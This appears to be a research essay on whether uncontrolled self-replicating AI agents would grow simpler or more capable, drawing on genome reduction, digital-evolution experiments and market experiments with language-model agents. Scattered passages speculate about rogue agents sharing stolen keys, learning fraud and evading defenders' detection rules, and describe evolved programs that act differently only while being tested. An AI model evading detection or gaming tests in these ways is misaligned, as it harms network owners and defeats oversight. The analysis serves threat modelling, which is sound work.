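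This method gives an estimate of about 2,500 genes for the common ancestor of archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Most living archaea have fewer. The ancestor of one large group of bacteria had about 3,000 genes, while its descendants the lactobacilli have 1,300 to 1,800. The last common ancestor of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells seems to have been genetically at least as complex as typical single-celled members of that group today. Wolf and Koonin conclude that genomes grow in short bursts, often when a major new group appears, and then shrink slowly over much longer periods.

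"Dominant" here refers to time. If a lineage gains 1,000 genes in 10 million years and then loses five per million years for the next 100 million, it spends over 90% of its history shrinking but ends up with 500 more genes than it started with. The thesis is therefore compatible with a long-term rise in complexity, and Wolf and Koonin accept that some lineages, including vertebrates, have become more complex over time. They also say that the data are insufficient to estimate accurately how much gain and loss each contributed in different groups.

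The reconstructions depend on assumptions about how often genes arise or move between species. One method allows each gene to be gained only once on the tree. If bacteria passed a gene to a distant relative, this method can wrongly place the gene in their common ancestor and infer losses in all the branches between them. This makes ancestral genomes look too large and losses too common. The archaeal reconstruction used a statistical method that allows repeated gains, so it is less prone to this error.

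Whether complexity was lost also depends on what counts as the organism. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to complex cells, descend from bacteria with several thousand genes, but animal mitochondria retain only 13 protein-coding genes. Meanwhile, the cells that contain them became far more complex than either those bacteria or the cells that first took them in.

AI agents might follow a similar pattern of bursts and decline. Between releases of new models, selection could remove whatever agents didn't need. When a developer released a better open-weight model, some agents could switch to it and gain many abilities at once. The population would then spend most of its history getting simpler, even if each generation of models left it more capable than the last.

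### Where complexity pays for itself

Most bacteria have not evolved minimal genomes. *Trophic Specialization Results in Genomic Reduction in Free-Living Marine Idiomarina Bacteria* gives the usual genome size of free-living bacteria as 3 to 6 million base pairs, at least twice that of *Pelagibacter*. Giovannoni and colleagues cite estimated averages of 4.7 million base pairs for soil bacteria and 1.6 million for bacteria in the Sargasso Sea, where nutrients are very scarce.

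Unlike *Pelagibacter*, bacteria with larger genomes can swim toward food, digest complex carbohydrates, and switch strategies when a new resource appears. In the open ocean, many of them are rare most of the time but multiply rapidly when conditions suit them. Small genomes are more common where conditions change little, because a cell there has less use for alternative ways of living.

Large brains are the clearest evidence that the benefits of intelligence can outweigh the energy it requires. Apes, dolphins, elephants, crows and parrots have unusually large brains for their body size, and these evolved in separate lineages. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and had a small brain. Octopuses evolved large brains independently of vertebrates. A passive trend away from minimum complexity could produce an occasional large brain, but it does not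 explain why an organ that uses so much energy has persisted for millions of years in so many lineages.

The benefit of intelligence often comes from food that other animals can't reach. New Caledonian crows use sticks to pull beetle larvae out of wood, and a few of these fatty larvae can meet a crow's energy needs for a day. Woodpeckers in many other parts of the world extract similar larvae with a specialized beak and tongue, but New Caledonia has no woodpeckers. A general ability to solve problems would likewise be worth more to AI agents where no specialized program already exploits the same opportunity with little compute.

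Intelligence also helps in unfamiliar places. When people have released birds outside their native range, species with larger brains for their body size have been more likely to establish themselves. An AI agent entering unfamiliar networks faces a somewhat similar problem.

Brains can shrink when their benefits no longer justify the energy they use. Domestic pigs, sheep and dogs have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors, probably in part because people feed and protect them. Large brains have evolved repeatedly but remain rare. Most animals are insects, worms and other small creatures that manage with far fewer neurons, as flies and guppies did in the selection experiments. This record supports the prediction that capable agents would persist in some niches, but not that they would become the most common kind.

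### Common, complex and consequential

The most common organisms in an ecosystem need not be the most complex, and either kind can have large effects. SAR11 bacteria are simple, but *Habitat-specificity in SAR11 is associated with a few genes under high selection* cites an estimate that they consume between 6% and 37% of the organic matter that photosynthesis produces in the ocean. Each cell consumes very little, so the total is large only because there are so many of them. The bacteria that supply usable nitrogen are rare, but they matter because other organisms depend on them. Humans make up only about a ten-thousandth of the mass of living things, yet they have changed most of the planet's land surface.

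Among AI agents, simple programs on idle laptops could likewise make up 99% of copies while the remaining 1% controlled most of the money or found the security weaknesses that all the others used.

### What genome size can say about AI

Genome size is a poor measure of what an organism can do. The largest bacterial genomes have almost as many genes as a fly's. *Polypodium* has a larger genome than the sea anemone *Nematostella*, and *Myxobolus honghuensis* has nearly as many genes as *Hydra* but a far simpler body. Shrinking genomes therefore don't show that selection usually removes intelligence, which bacteria never had.

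The comparison works better for resources. *Pelagibacter* economizes on nitrogen because it is scarce and every new cell needs it. For an AI agent, disk space is usually cheap, while memory and processor time are not. Selection for economy would put much more pressure on the size of the model an agent runs than on its stored notes and tools, which could accumulate like the repetitive DNA in *Kudoa*. For a text-file agent, the pressure would fall on how often it calls a model and how much each call costs.

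## Digital organisms: programs that shrink and programs that grow complex

Digital organisms are self-copying programs that researchers evolve on virtual computers. These are simulated machines with their own instruction languages, so the programs can't copy themselves onto real computers. Researchers can count a program's instructions, run it to see what it does, and save all its ancestors, whereas biologists can only infer what an ancient bacterium was able to do.

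*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to evolve programs. In the first, a breeder scenario, a researcher writes a formula that scores each program, and the computer copies the best scorers. In the second, which is closer to an ecosystem scenario, programs compete for processor time and memory with no set goal. But the researcher still decides how the virtual computer shares out its resources, and a small change to that rule can determine whether programs shrink or grow.

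### Tierra's shrinking programs

The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a well-known competition of the second kind. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes starting it with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The whole process takes 839 steps. The copy then gets its own virtual processor. Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and once it is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Random bit flips cause mutations.

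If every program gets the same number of steps per turn, shorter programs finish copying sooner. Under selection for small size, the shortest self-copying program that evolved had 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps per copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Its shorter length explains a factor of about 3.6, and using fewer steps for each instruction copied explains the rest. Spiegelman's RNA similarly became both shorter and quicker to copy per nucleotide. In other runs, programs shrank to 27 or 30 instructions and got no shorter however long the run continued, apparently because no small change could improve them.

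Small differences in length mattered less than wasted steps. When Ray let programs of different sizes compete without mutation, those with 79 and 80 instructions coexisted, and one with 93 took about six million steps to die out. But a program of 89 instructions that used about 40% more steps than normal died out in under a million steps.

A program can become shorter while its copying method becomes more complex. After 15 billion steps, one run contained a program of 36 instructions, less than half the length of its ancestor. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Programmers use the same technique and call it unrolling the loop.

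### Parasites in Tierra

Each routine in a Tierra program begins with a short marker, and a program jumps to a routine by searching nearby memory for that marker. In the ancestor, flipping a single bit can turn the marker for the copying routine into the one for the end of the program. A mutant with this change measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring still multiplied by using the copying routine of a nearby complete program, since Tierra lets programs run their neighbors' code but not overwrite it. When complete programs became scarce, most of these parasites could no longer find one and died, and their hosts recovered.

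| Program | Instructions | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | its own copying routine |
| First parasite | 45 | a neighbor's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | its own routine, which the first parasite can't exploit for long |
| Later parasite | 51 | the resistant host's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | its own routine, and the processors of parasites that use it |
| Social program | 61 | its own routine, but only next to similar programs |
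| Cheater | 27 | control intercepted as it passes between social programs |
| Smallest self-copier | 22 | its own routine |

Hyper-parasites exploit parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the address and length that the parasite's processor was using with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor makes hyper-parasites from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Social programs 24% shorter than the ancestor then took over. Ray thinks they spread because relying on neighbors allowed them to shrink.

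Parasites therefore produced new behavior in Tierra, but not longer programs, because the best defense fit within the ancestor's 80 instructions. They also helped programs of different sizes coexist. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest remained. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

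### Making length free

Ray could also adjust how much processor time longer programs received. A setting called SlicePow gives a program of length ℓ processor time in proportion to

ℓ^SlicePow

When SlicePow is 0, all programs get equal processor time, so parsimony pressure is strongest. When it is 1, a program twice as long gets twice the time, which makes up for the longer copying. If copying time is proportional to length, the growth rate of a program of length ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(SlicePow − 1). Doubling the length then halves the growth rate when SlicePow is 0, but lowers it by only 7% at 0.9 and 3% at 0.95.

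In Ray's runs without a penalty for length, programs stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long for at least 178 million steps, and in one case for 1.44 billion. Then, within one or two million steps, they jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions. When longer programs got more than a proportional share of running time, one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions. But Ray measured only the programs' length, not how much of their code did anything.

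Standish (2006), in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, measured both. His complexity score counts the instructions that matter to a program's behavior, which he tested by pairing the program with every other program from the same run. An instruction counts fully if every replacement would change the results, and not at all if none would. A program of 100 instructions has a complexity of 40 if 60 of them could be anything and the rest count fully.

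With full parsimony pressure, evolution produced extremely simple programs. Without any, programs grew quickly but filled up with junk and did not become more complex. The run ended when a single program occupied more than half the memory, leaving no room for a copy of it. Removing the pressure had eliminated a reason for programs to lose abilities, but it gave them no reason to gain any.

Standish then tried settings from 0.9 to 1, each for up to ten billion steps. Complexity peaked at 0.95 to 0.96, where one program was nearly twice as complex as the ancestor. A slight penalty may be enough to clear out junk without removing useful additions. Standish calls the experiment a small pilot and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The increase also didn't last. In the best run, the most complex program appeared within the first 50 million steps, and after about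 four billion steps only simple ones arose. Settings below 0.9 were already known to make programs shrink, so a modest penalty is enough to push evolution toward simplicity when extra abilities bring no reward.

Complexity could instead build up in the relationships among programs. In *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2018), Standish measured how much information it takes to describe which Tierra programs interact with which, and how strongly. These networks were far more complex than randomly rearranged versions with the same links. But most of the complexity was still in the individual programs. A network contained only 250 to 400 bits of information, while each of its roughly 100 types of program averaged 150 to 200 bits.

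An AI agent's stored notes and tools could fill up with junk in the same way, so their growth would be weak evidence that the agent was becoming more capable.

### Paying programs to compute

In Avida, another virtual world, programs can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a difficult ability evolves. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, 15 for copying and 35 that did nothing. Each program received processor time in proportion to its length, so long programs were not penalized.

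A program could multiply its processor time by reading strings of 32 bits and writing out the correct result of a logic function. The only logic operation in Avida's language is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so programs have to build every other function from it. The hardest of the nine functions that earned time was EQU, which marks the positions where two strings match. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The easiest functions doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

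| What earned processor time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| all nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| all except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

EQU evolved only when programs were also rewarded for simpler functions, because they built it from parts they already used for those functions. No single simpler function was essential. The populations that could earn time only from EQU never evolved it, even though they tested more variants than the others, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. They tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations. The large reward for EQU had no effect on them because no program ever came close enough to performing EQU to receive it.

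In 13 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it also made the program copy itself less efficiently. In 20 of the 23, that mutation would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. Most of these programs were longer than the ancestor, and the longest had 356 instructions.

Avida's rewards were extremely large, however. They multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the most common program at the end performed all nine and had 83 instructions, 66% more than the ancestor. With rewards this large, the extra length would hardly have mattered even if it had been penalized. The rewards also stayed the same no matter how many programs earned them, whereas AI agents would compete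 with one another for paid work.

A population needs intermediate rewards for abilities it has to evolve itself, but not for those an agent gets by switching to a better model. If uncontrolled agents depended on random changes to become good at a long, difficult kind of fraud, they would probably need to profit from simpler frauds along the way.

### Parasites that make hosts more complex

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues tested whether programs would evolve difficult functions that brought no greater reward than easy ones. They used a version of Avida with parasites. Each program had to perform at least one of nine logic functions, no matter which, to get the resources it needed to copy itself. A parasite could infect a host if both performed the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor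 time.

After 500,000 time units, EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Average complexity, measured by the number of NAND operations needed for a host's hardest function, rose slightly even without parasites. Zaman and colleagues compare that small rise to the walk of Gould's drunkard, because the ancestor performed one of the two simplest functions and had little room to become simpler.

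Hosts that changed functions to escape parasites moved to harder ones because the parasites kept their old abilities. If parasites had lost those abilities, both sides could have alternated between the two easiest functions forever. A typical parasite could perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Returning to an old function therefore gave a host little protection, and the functions that parasites had not yet evolved were mostly harder ones.

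To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues replaced the populations with a contest between one host and one parasite at a time. They picked a mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a mutant parasite that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. A parasite in this contest gained little from keeping its old abilities. The hosts became no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

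Other experiments removed the parasites or prevented them from responding to the hosts. Removing the parasites halfway through a run led to much less complex hosts, but they were still more complex than hosts that had never had parasites. Hosts that faced a fixed set of parasites from the middle of an earlier run also became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them. The same was true when the parasites changed exactly as they had in the earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did.

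Defenders who keep every old detection rule resemble these parasites. An AI agent could not evade them by returning to a method they had already blocked, so it would need a new one. Whether this favored smarter agents would depend on how many easy methods were left. Avida offers only nine functions, two of which take a single NAND operation, so hosts soon ran out of easy alternatives. Agents on the internet may have many more easy methods available. Blocking whole classes of simple methods would favor capable agents much more strongly than blocking them one at a time.

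### Slowing down to resist parasites

Programs in Stringmol, a virtual chemistry, stick to other programs and copy those rather than themselves, as an RNA copying enzyme would. This makes them especially vulnerable to parasites, which only have to stick to a replicator to be copied. A parasite that has lost its copying code is also shorter, so it can be copied sooner, because copying proceeds one symbol at a time.

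In earlier experiments, where any program could meet any other, such parasites quickly drove everything extinct. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, placed the programs on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each could interact only with its immediate neighbors. Replicators spread into empty areas in waves, with parasites following. The grid gave some replicators time to escape, as the droplets did in the RNA experiments. Even so, 12 of the 20 runs ended in extinction, while the other eight lasted the full two million time steps.

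At first, programs became shorter in all but one of the surviving runs. But the time they took to copy hardly fell, and in the second half of the runs, both length and copying time mostly increased. Hickinbotham and colleagues examined one run in detail to find out why.

By 600,000 steps, the most common replicator had become shorter than the original, but it had also started overwriting itself with its own code, symbol by symbol, before copying its partner. This seemingly pointless step slowed all copying, including the copying of parasites, and so reduced the advantage of being short. For example, if a replicator takes 100 steps to copy and a parasite takes 50, the parasite multiplies twice as fast. If the replicator adds 100 steps to every copy it makes, the times become 200 and 150, and the parasite multiplies only a third faster.

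By 680,000 steps, some replicators could also distinguish their own kind from parasites. Before copying, such a replicator passed control to its partner's code, and it went ahead only if the partner passed control back. Replicators of the same kind contained the instruction needed to do this, but a short parasite did not. One parasite that earlier replicators had copied in 129 steps now spent 218 steps attached to a replicator without being copied, and it couldn't attach to another during that time. The check also slowed the copying of their own kind, which took these replicators 262 steps, compared with 183 for the replicators they competed with.

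Parasites that could pass the check soon appeared. New ones kept arising from replicators that had lost their copying code but kept the part that satisfied the check, rather than descending from older parasites. The replicators then evolved further checks, and by 1.5 million steps the grid was nearly full and only 323 of 5,671 interactions involved a parasite being copied.

The checks were now a burden with little benefit, so selection favored efficiency again. The replicators lost their defenses and became shorter, and parasites returned. Selection had favored more complex replicators only while parasites were common.

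A similar cycle could occur among AI agents that share stolen access keys or working attack code. Agents might start to demand proof that another agent is a close copy before helping it, which would require extra work and some ability to detect deception. The most troublesome freeloaders would be the agents' own descendants that had stopped finding new keys but could still prove they were close copies. If freeloaders became rare, agents that skipped the checks would spread again.

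### Programs that begin as random bytes

Ray, Lenski and Hickinbotham all started with human-written replicators. In two studies from 2026, replicators arose by themselves from random bytes, and problem-solving evolved alongside copying. Both studies used the machine language of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, and programs of exactly 32 bytes. When two programs meet, the computer joins them into one 64-byte block of memory and runs the code. A program reproduces if running the code overwrites the other program with a copy of the first.

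In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 programs among 32 areas, each with its own mathematical formula to calculate. In each round, a program that calculated its formula correctly had a 100% chance of being allowed to interact with another program, before any deduction for running time, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Calculating the formula did not copy the program, so it also needed working code for copying.

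The first successful replicators used a long chain of simple instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of problems solved fell, because they had no room for anything except copying. Later, some replicators used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes. After these took over, the number of problems solved rose. Compact replicators also took over when solving problems earned no reward, because they withstood mutations better, but they did so faster when there were problems to solve.

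When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instructions, a replicator with a short copying loop eventually evolved. Without rewards for solving problems, this replicator failed to take over within ten million rounds. In these experiments, simpler copying and greater ability went together because the code for copying and the code for solving problems had to fit into the same small space. When the computer copied the programs, so that they needed no copying code, they solved more of the harder problems. AI agents are closer to this last case, since the operating system copies their files.

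Cicala and colleagues also charged successful programs for the time they spent calculating. A program that took k steps, out of a maximum of 512, had a chance of interacting equal to

1 − C × k/512

where C ranged from 0 to 0.7 in different runs. As C increased, programs used fewer steps, mainly because they evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. But solutions emerged just as often. The formula suggests why. Even at the highest charge, a program that solved its problem in 100 steps had an 86% chance of interacting, and one that used all 512 steps still had a 30% chance, the same as a program that failed. The charge could make a slow solution less valuable, but never worse than no solution. An AI agent has no such guarantee, because it can spend more on computing than it earns.

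In a few runs, programs evolved to stop early only while the computer was testing them. One of the processor's registers contained the problem's input during a test and was always zero when programs met, so a program could check it to tell whether it was being tested. Stopping early only during tests saved time there without interfering with copying.

Without contact between areas, programs solved nothing beyond the simplest type of formula. When 5% of meetings were with a program from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for harder ones. Programs did worse when there was too much contact, and giving an entire population of 524,288 programs a single problem didn't help either. As in Avida, rewards for simpler problems helped programs evolve solutions to harder ones, but here those rewards were in different areas.

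### When every step uses energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave each program 24 units of energy per round. Every instruction it ran used one unit, including the instructions for copying. In each pair, the program with more energy ran faster. Programs could take energy from their partners, but a fifth of what they took was lost.

Taking energy from another program gives an immediate advantage, yet it remained uncommon. It drained the energy both programs needed to run, so a program that took too much often couldn't finish copying itself. Energy lost during transfer doesn't fully explain the rarity, because in a version where taking energy was easier to evolve, about a fifth of the programs did it whether 25% or 95% of the energy reached the taker.

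In another experiment, Jha and colleagues let programs earn energy by adding numbers, gave them free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, and varied that threshold. The more free energy was available, the fewer problems the programs solved. Similarly, the complex types among Seoane and Solé's guessers won when rewards were small. In both cases, scarcity favored complexity only because the more complex programs could get resources that simpler ones couldn't. For AI agents, a large supply of stolen computing power would make the ability to earn money less useful, while a shortage would make it more useful to agents that could earn enough to pay for their own computing.

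Programs that interacted only with neighbors evolved more complex copying code than programs that met at random, even when energy was spread evenly. The difference was greater when some places had much more energy than others. In that case, programs that met at random remained simple and had little energy, whereas with local contact, efficient programs evolved in rich areas and later spread to poorer ones. Complexity was measured by how well a file-compression program could shrink the population's code, which reflects structure more than ability. But local contact also led programs to solve more of the problems that required reading a partner's number.

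### What decides the direction

| Experiment | What extra ability earned | Parasites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra, equal time for all programs | nothing | yes | length fell from 80 to as little as 22 |
| Tierra, no penalty for length | nothing | yes | long programs full of junk |
| Avida, nine functions pay | 2 to 32 times the processor time per function | no | hardest function in 23 of 50 populations |
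| Avida, all functions pay equally | nothing directly | no | hardest function in 0 of 50 |
| Avida, all functions pay equally | escape from parasites | yes | hardest function in 17 of 50 |
| Stringmol on a grid | protection from parasites | yes | 12 of 20 runs extinct, survivors grew more complex while parasites were common |

The penalty for length determines how much extra processor time an ability must give a program in order to spread. Suppose an ability adds 20 instructions to an 80-instruction program. If all programs get equal processor time, copying takes about 25% longer, so the ability spreads only if it gives the program over 25% more time. At a SlicePow of 0.95, a gain of just over 1% would be enough. Tierra offered no reward for abilities at either setting, and Avida's smallest reward was a 100% gain. Neither system shows what would happen if an ability gave a program 10% or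 30% more time, which may be the range that matters for AI agents choosing between a small model and a slightly larger one.

Parasites can lead selection to favor ability even if nobody rewards it, but only once the simple ways to escape them have run out. In Tierra, a host could defend itself without getting longer. In Avida, most of the remaining functions a host could use to escape were harder, and in Stringmol, a replicator had to add checks to its code. Spatial structure affects whether a defended replicator lives long enough to benefit, and whether its copies or its parasites fill the space around it.

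All of these programs were tiny, and most began with no ability except copying, so they had much more to gain than to lose. An AI agent would start with abilities its developer had built. In the closest comparison, Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could perform only EQU, the hardest function. With parasites, the hosts' average complexity fell quickly as some escaped the parasites by switching to simpler functions, then leveled off at about 3 on the five-point scale. Without parasites, it ended up significantly lower. In both cases, the hosts reached about the same level as populations that had started with the simplest function under the same conditions, so their initial advantage had disappeared.

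## Selection experiments on language-model agents

An AI agent's prompt affects how much of its model's ability the agent uses, so selection among prompts can change what agents do even when the model stays the same. Pilgrim and colleagues tested this by letting agents compete in two simulated markets, one that fined them for errors and one that charged them for computation.

### Two markets for arithmetic

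All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, the agents all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and had to answer without a calculator.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters' program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewriting and was instructed only to vary the prompt. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan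 for the market they were in.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times and a neutral condition ten times. The neutral condition had no payments, and in each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Share of largest lineage |
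|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Accuracy and token use also rose in the neutral condition, although with only ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, rewriting by a language model tends to produce prompts that ask for more thorough work, whereas random mutations tend to make complex organisms simpler. Such a bias would have reinforced selection in the accuracy market and opposed it in the token market. Compared with the neutral condition, final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and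 token use were significantly lower in the token market. Token use rose in the accuracy market, but selection may not be the cause.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, even though both conditions replaced about two agents per round, so turnover alone doesn't explain it. Most of the copies came from a few terse prompts.

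### Why accuracy fell when only tokens had a price

Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning they change together under selection because they share a cause. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the intermediate steps, so a prompt that forbids this saves tokens but leads to more wrong answers. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

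Quantitative genetics has a standard formula for this effect. If selection acts directly on only one trait, the average of a second trait changes each generation by

Δz₂ = G₁₂ β₁

where β₁ is the strength of selection on the first trait and G₁₂ is the heritable covariance between the two. Pressure to save computation can therefore make agents less capable even if nothing selects against capability. But the covariance depends on the agent's tools. With a calculator, a terse agent could get the right answer, and saving tokens would do much less harm.

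The token market also paid for wrong answers. If a correct answer had instead earned P units and a wrong one nothing, with each token still costing 1 unit, an accurate agent with the accuracy market's final averages would make 0.94P − 443 units per round. A terse agent with the token market's averages would make 0.10P − 160. The accurate agent would break even at P = 471 and the terse agent at P = 1,600. The terse agent would do better only when P was below about 337, where both would lose money. The collapse in accuracy is therefore a fair model of markets where nobody checks the work, but not of markets where agents must succeed to get paid.

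Neither market priced both traits, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up that does. Every agent used the same model, so the terse agents cost less to run but were no smaller. The agents also didn't copy themselves. The experimenters' program copied successful agents at no charge to them, so the experiment tested running costs but not copying costs.

### Language models that make their own offspring

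In Hintze's experiments, tiny language models did reproduce, and their resource use could evolve. In the lineage that lost its attention layer, selection for copying with little computation greatly reduced the operations needed per copy. However, Hintze selected the block-catching lineage only on its game score, so nothing in the experiment favored undoing a second-step mutation that broke the rule for stopping training early. After this mutation, most of the lineage's models trained for as long as their limits allowed, which doubled the operations per copy from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion.

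The block-catchers became more capable without a longer genome. Their controller was a table of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. A table that ignores memory can handle at most 77.5% of the falling blocks correctly. The lineage beat that score within eight steps, and its final, perfect table relied on memory. The model's training also deliberately varied the table's letters, so offspring could try new ways of playing while usually keeping their copying code intact. A similar search without a language model improved about as quickly, so the language model gave no advantage.

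Hintze also tested models that passed on their weights directly. Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote a program that contained a controller for the same game and code to copy the weights with a few random changes. A model's fitness rose by 20% for each of 80 trials that its controller handled correctly. The ancestor handled 40, so a perfect player would have been almost 1,500 times as fit as the ancestor. Hintze evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. On average, the models that could still reproduce improved only from 50% correct to between 57% and 60%.

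Most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. In 12 others, some models had disabled the line of code that altered the weights. These models took over because mutation no longer broke their offspring, but they could no longer improve. Even a very large reward for capability may have little effect if variation is undirected and endangers replication. An agent that switches to another published model avoids much of this danger, because people have already trained that model to work.

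Copying can also reduce capability without any selection for simplicity. The child that Hintze trained on the output of Qwen3-0.6B learned to reproduce its genome long before it learned most of what its parent knew. After about a billion tokens of training, most of the child's own offspring worked. The child did worst on text unlike what its parent writes unprompted. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, but measured only the first. Such a lineage could keep copying itself while becoming less capable, until it fell below its capability floor.

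### Small and large models paying for their own words

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made models of different sizes pay for their own computation. Five agents, each running on a different model, started with a store of energy and used some of it for every token they wrote. A call that produced T tokens on a model with S billion parameters used

0.015 × T × √S

units, so a 9-billion-parameter model paid 1.5 times as much per token as a 4-billion one. The agents earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions correctly, with 200 units for an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one. Agents that chose the same question and got it right split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped unless another donated some. Each run lasted 30 rounds, and Hansen and colleagues repeated each setting five times.

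In the table, the agents' instructions were to maximize their own energy. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the reported averages.

| Model | Rounds active, with size charge | Energy earned per unit spent, with size charge | Energy earned per unit spent, no size charge | Profit per round, no size charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 109 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 62 |
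| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 1.42 | 2.76 | 125 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 1.74 | 85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 1.51 | 78 |

With the size charge, the three smallest models survived every run and the two larger ones always ran out of energy. The 9-billion-parameter model used more than three times as much energy per round as any of the three smallest, mostly because it wrote more. The extra writing did not bring in as much energy as it used.

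Without the size charge, every model survived. The two larger models still earned the least per unit spent, but they made more profit per round than Nemotron. If all five agents needed the same amount of energy to make a copy, as text-file replicators roughly would, the larger models would outgrow Nemotron but not the other two small models. If that energy rose in proportion to model size, all three small models would outgrow both larger ones.

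When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximize the group's total energy instead, the small models donated energy to revive the larger ones. The larger models stayed active longer, and two of the small ones then ran out of energy in some runs. Models that use more energy than they earn can evidently persist if others support them, but here the supporting agents had instructions to help the group.

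The five models cover a narrow range of sizes and differ in other ways. The agents also did not reproduce, so the experiment measured which ones could support themselves, not which would leave the most copies.

### When smarter agents make the group worse off

Agents that compete for the same resource also affect one another's income. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied groups of seven agents sharing a resource that could serve only C of them at a time. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If no more than C tried, those that tried scored a point and the others lost one. If more tried, the resource was overloaded, and those that had held back scored the point.

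The agents ran on small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. If f is the predicted chance that demand will stay within capacity, an agent tried with probability

p f + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and one with p = 0 does the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, agents ran on different models and adjusted p as they gained experience. The most sophisticated could also sense one another's dispositions and form groups. The simplest agents just tried at random with probability C/7.

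When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. Above that capacity, the most sophisticated populations had almost no overload. This happened because learning leads agents to act together, which makes demand vary more. The variance in demand from seven agents is proportional to 7 if they decide independently, to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 if they split into two blocs of three and one agent acting alone, and to 49 if all seven act as one. Large swings in demand often exceed a small capacity, but a large capacity can serve a bloc of three or four.

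However, the comparison gave the simple agents an advantage, because their probability of trying was already matched to the capacity, which the other agents did not know. Johnson's ladder of sophistication also does not rank agents by model size. Mori and Johnson (2026) did compare larger and smaller commercial models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, with four agents and a capacity of two. The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% expected from random choice. But the agents' assigned personalities and the way the experiment randomized their choices may explain part of the difference.

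Some agents did well even when the group did badly. With a capacity of one, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, yet its agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. They could have won by using the resource in at most the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so they won at least three quarters of all rounds by staying away. An AI agent could not use points like these to make a new copy of itself, because it would need the resource itself.

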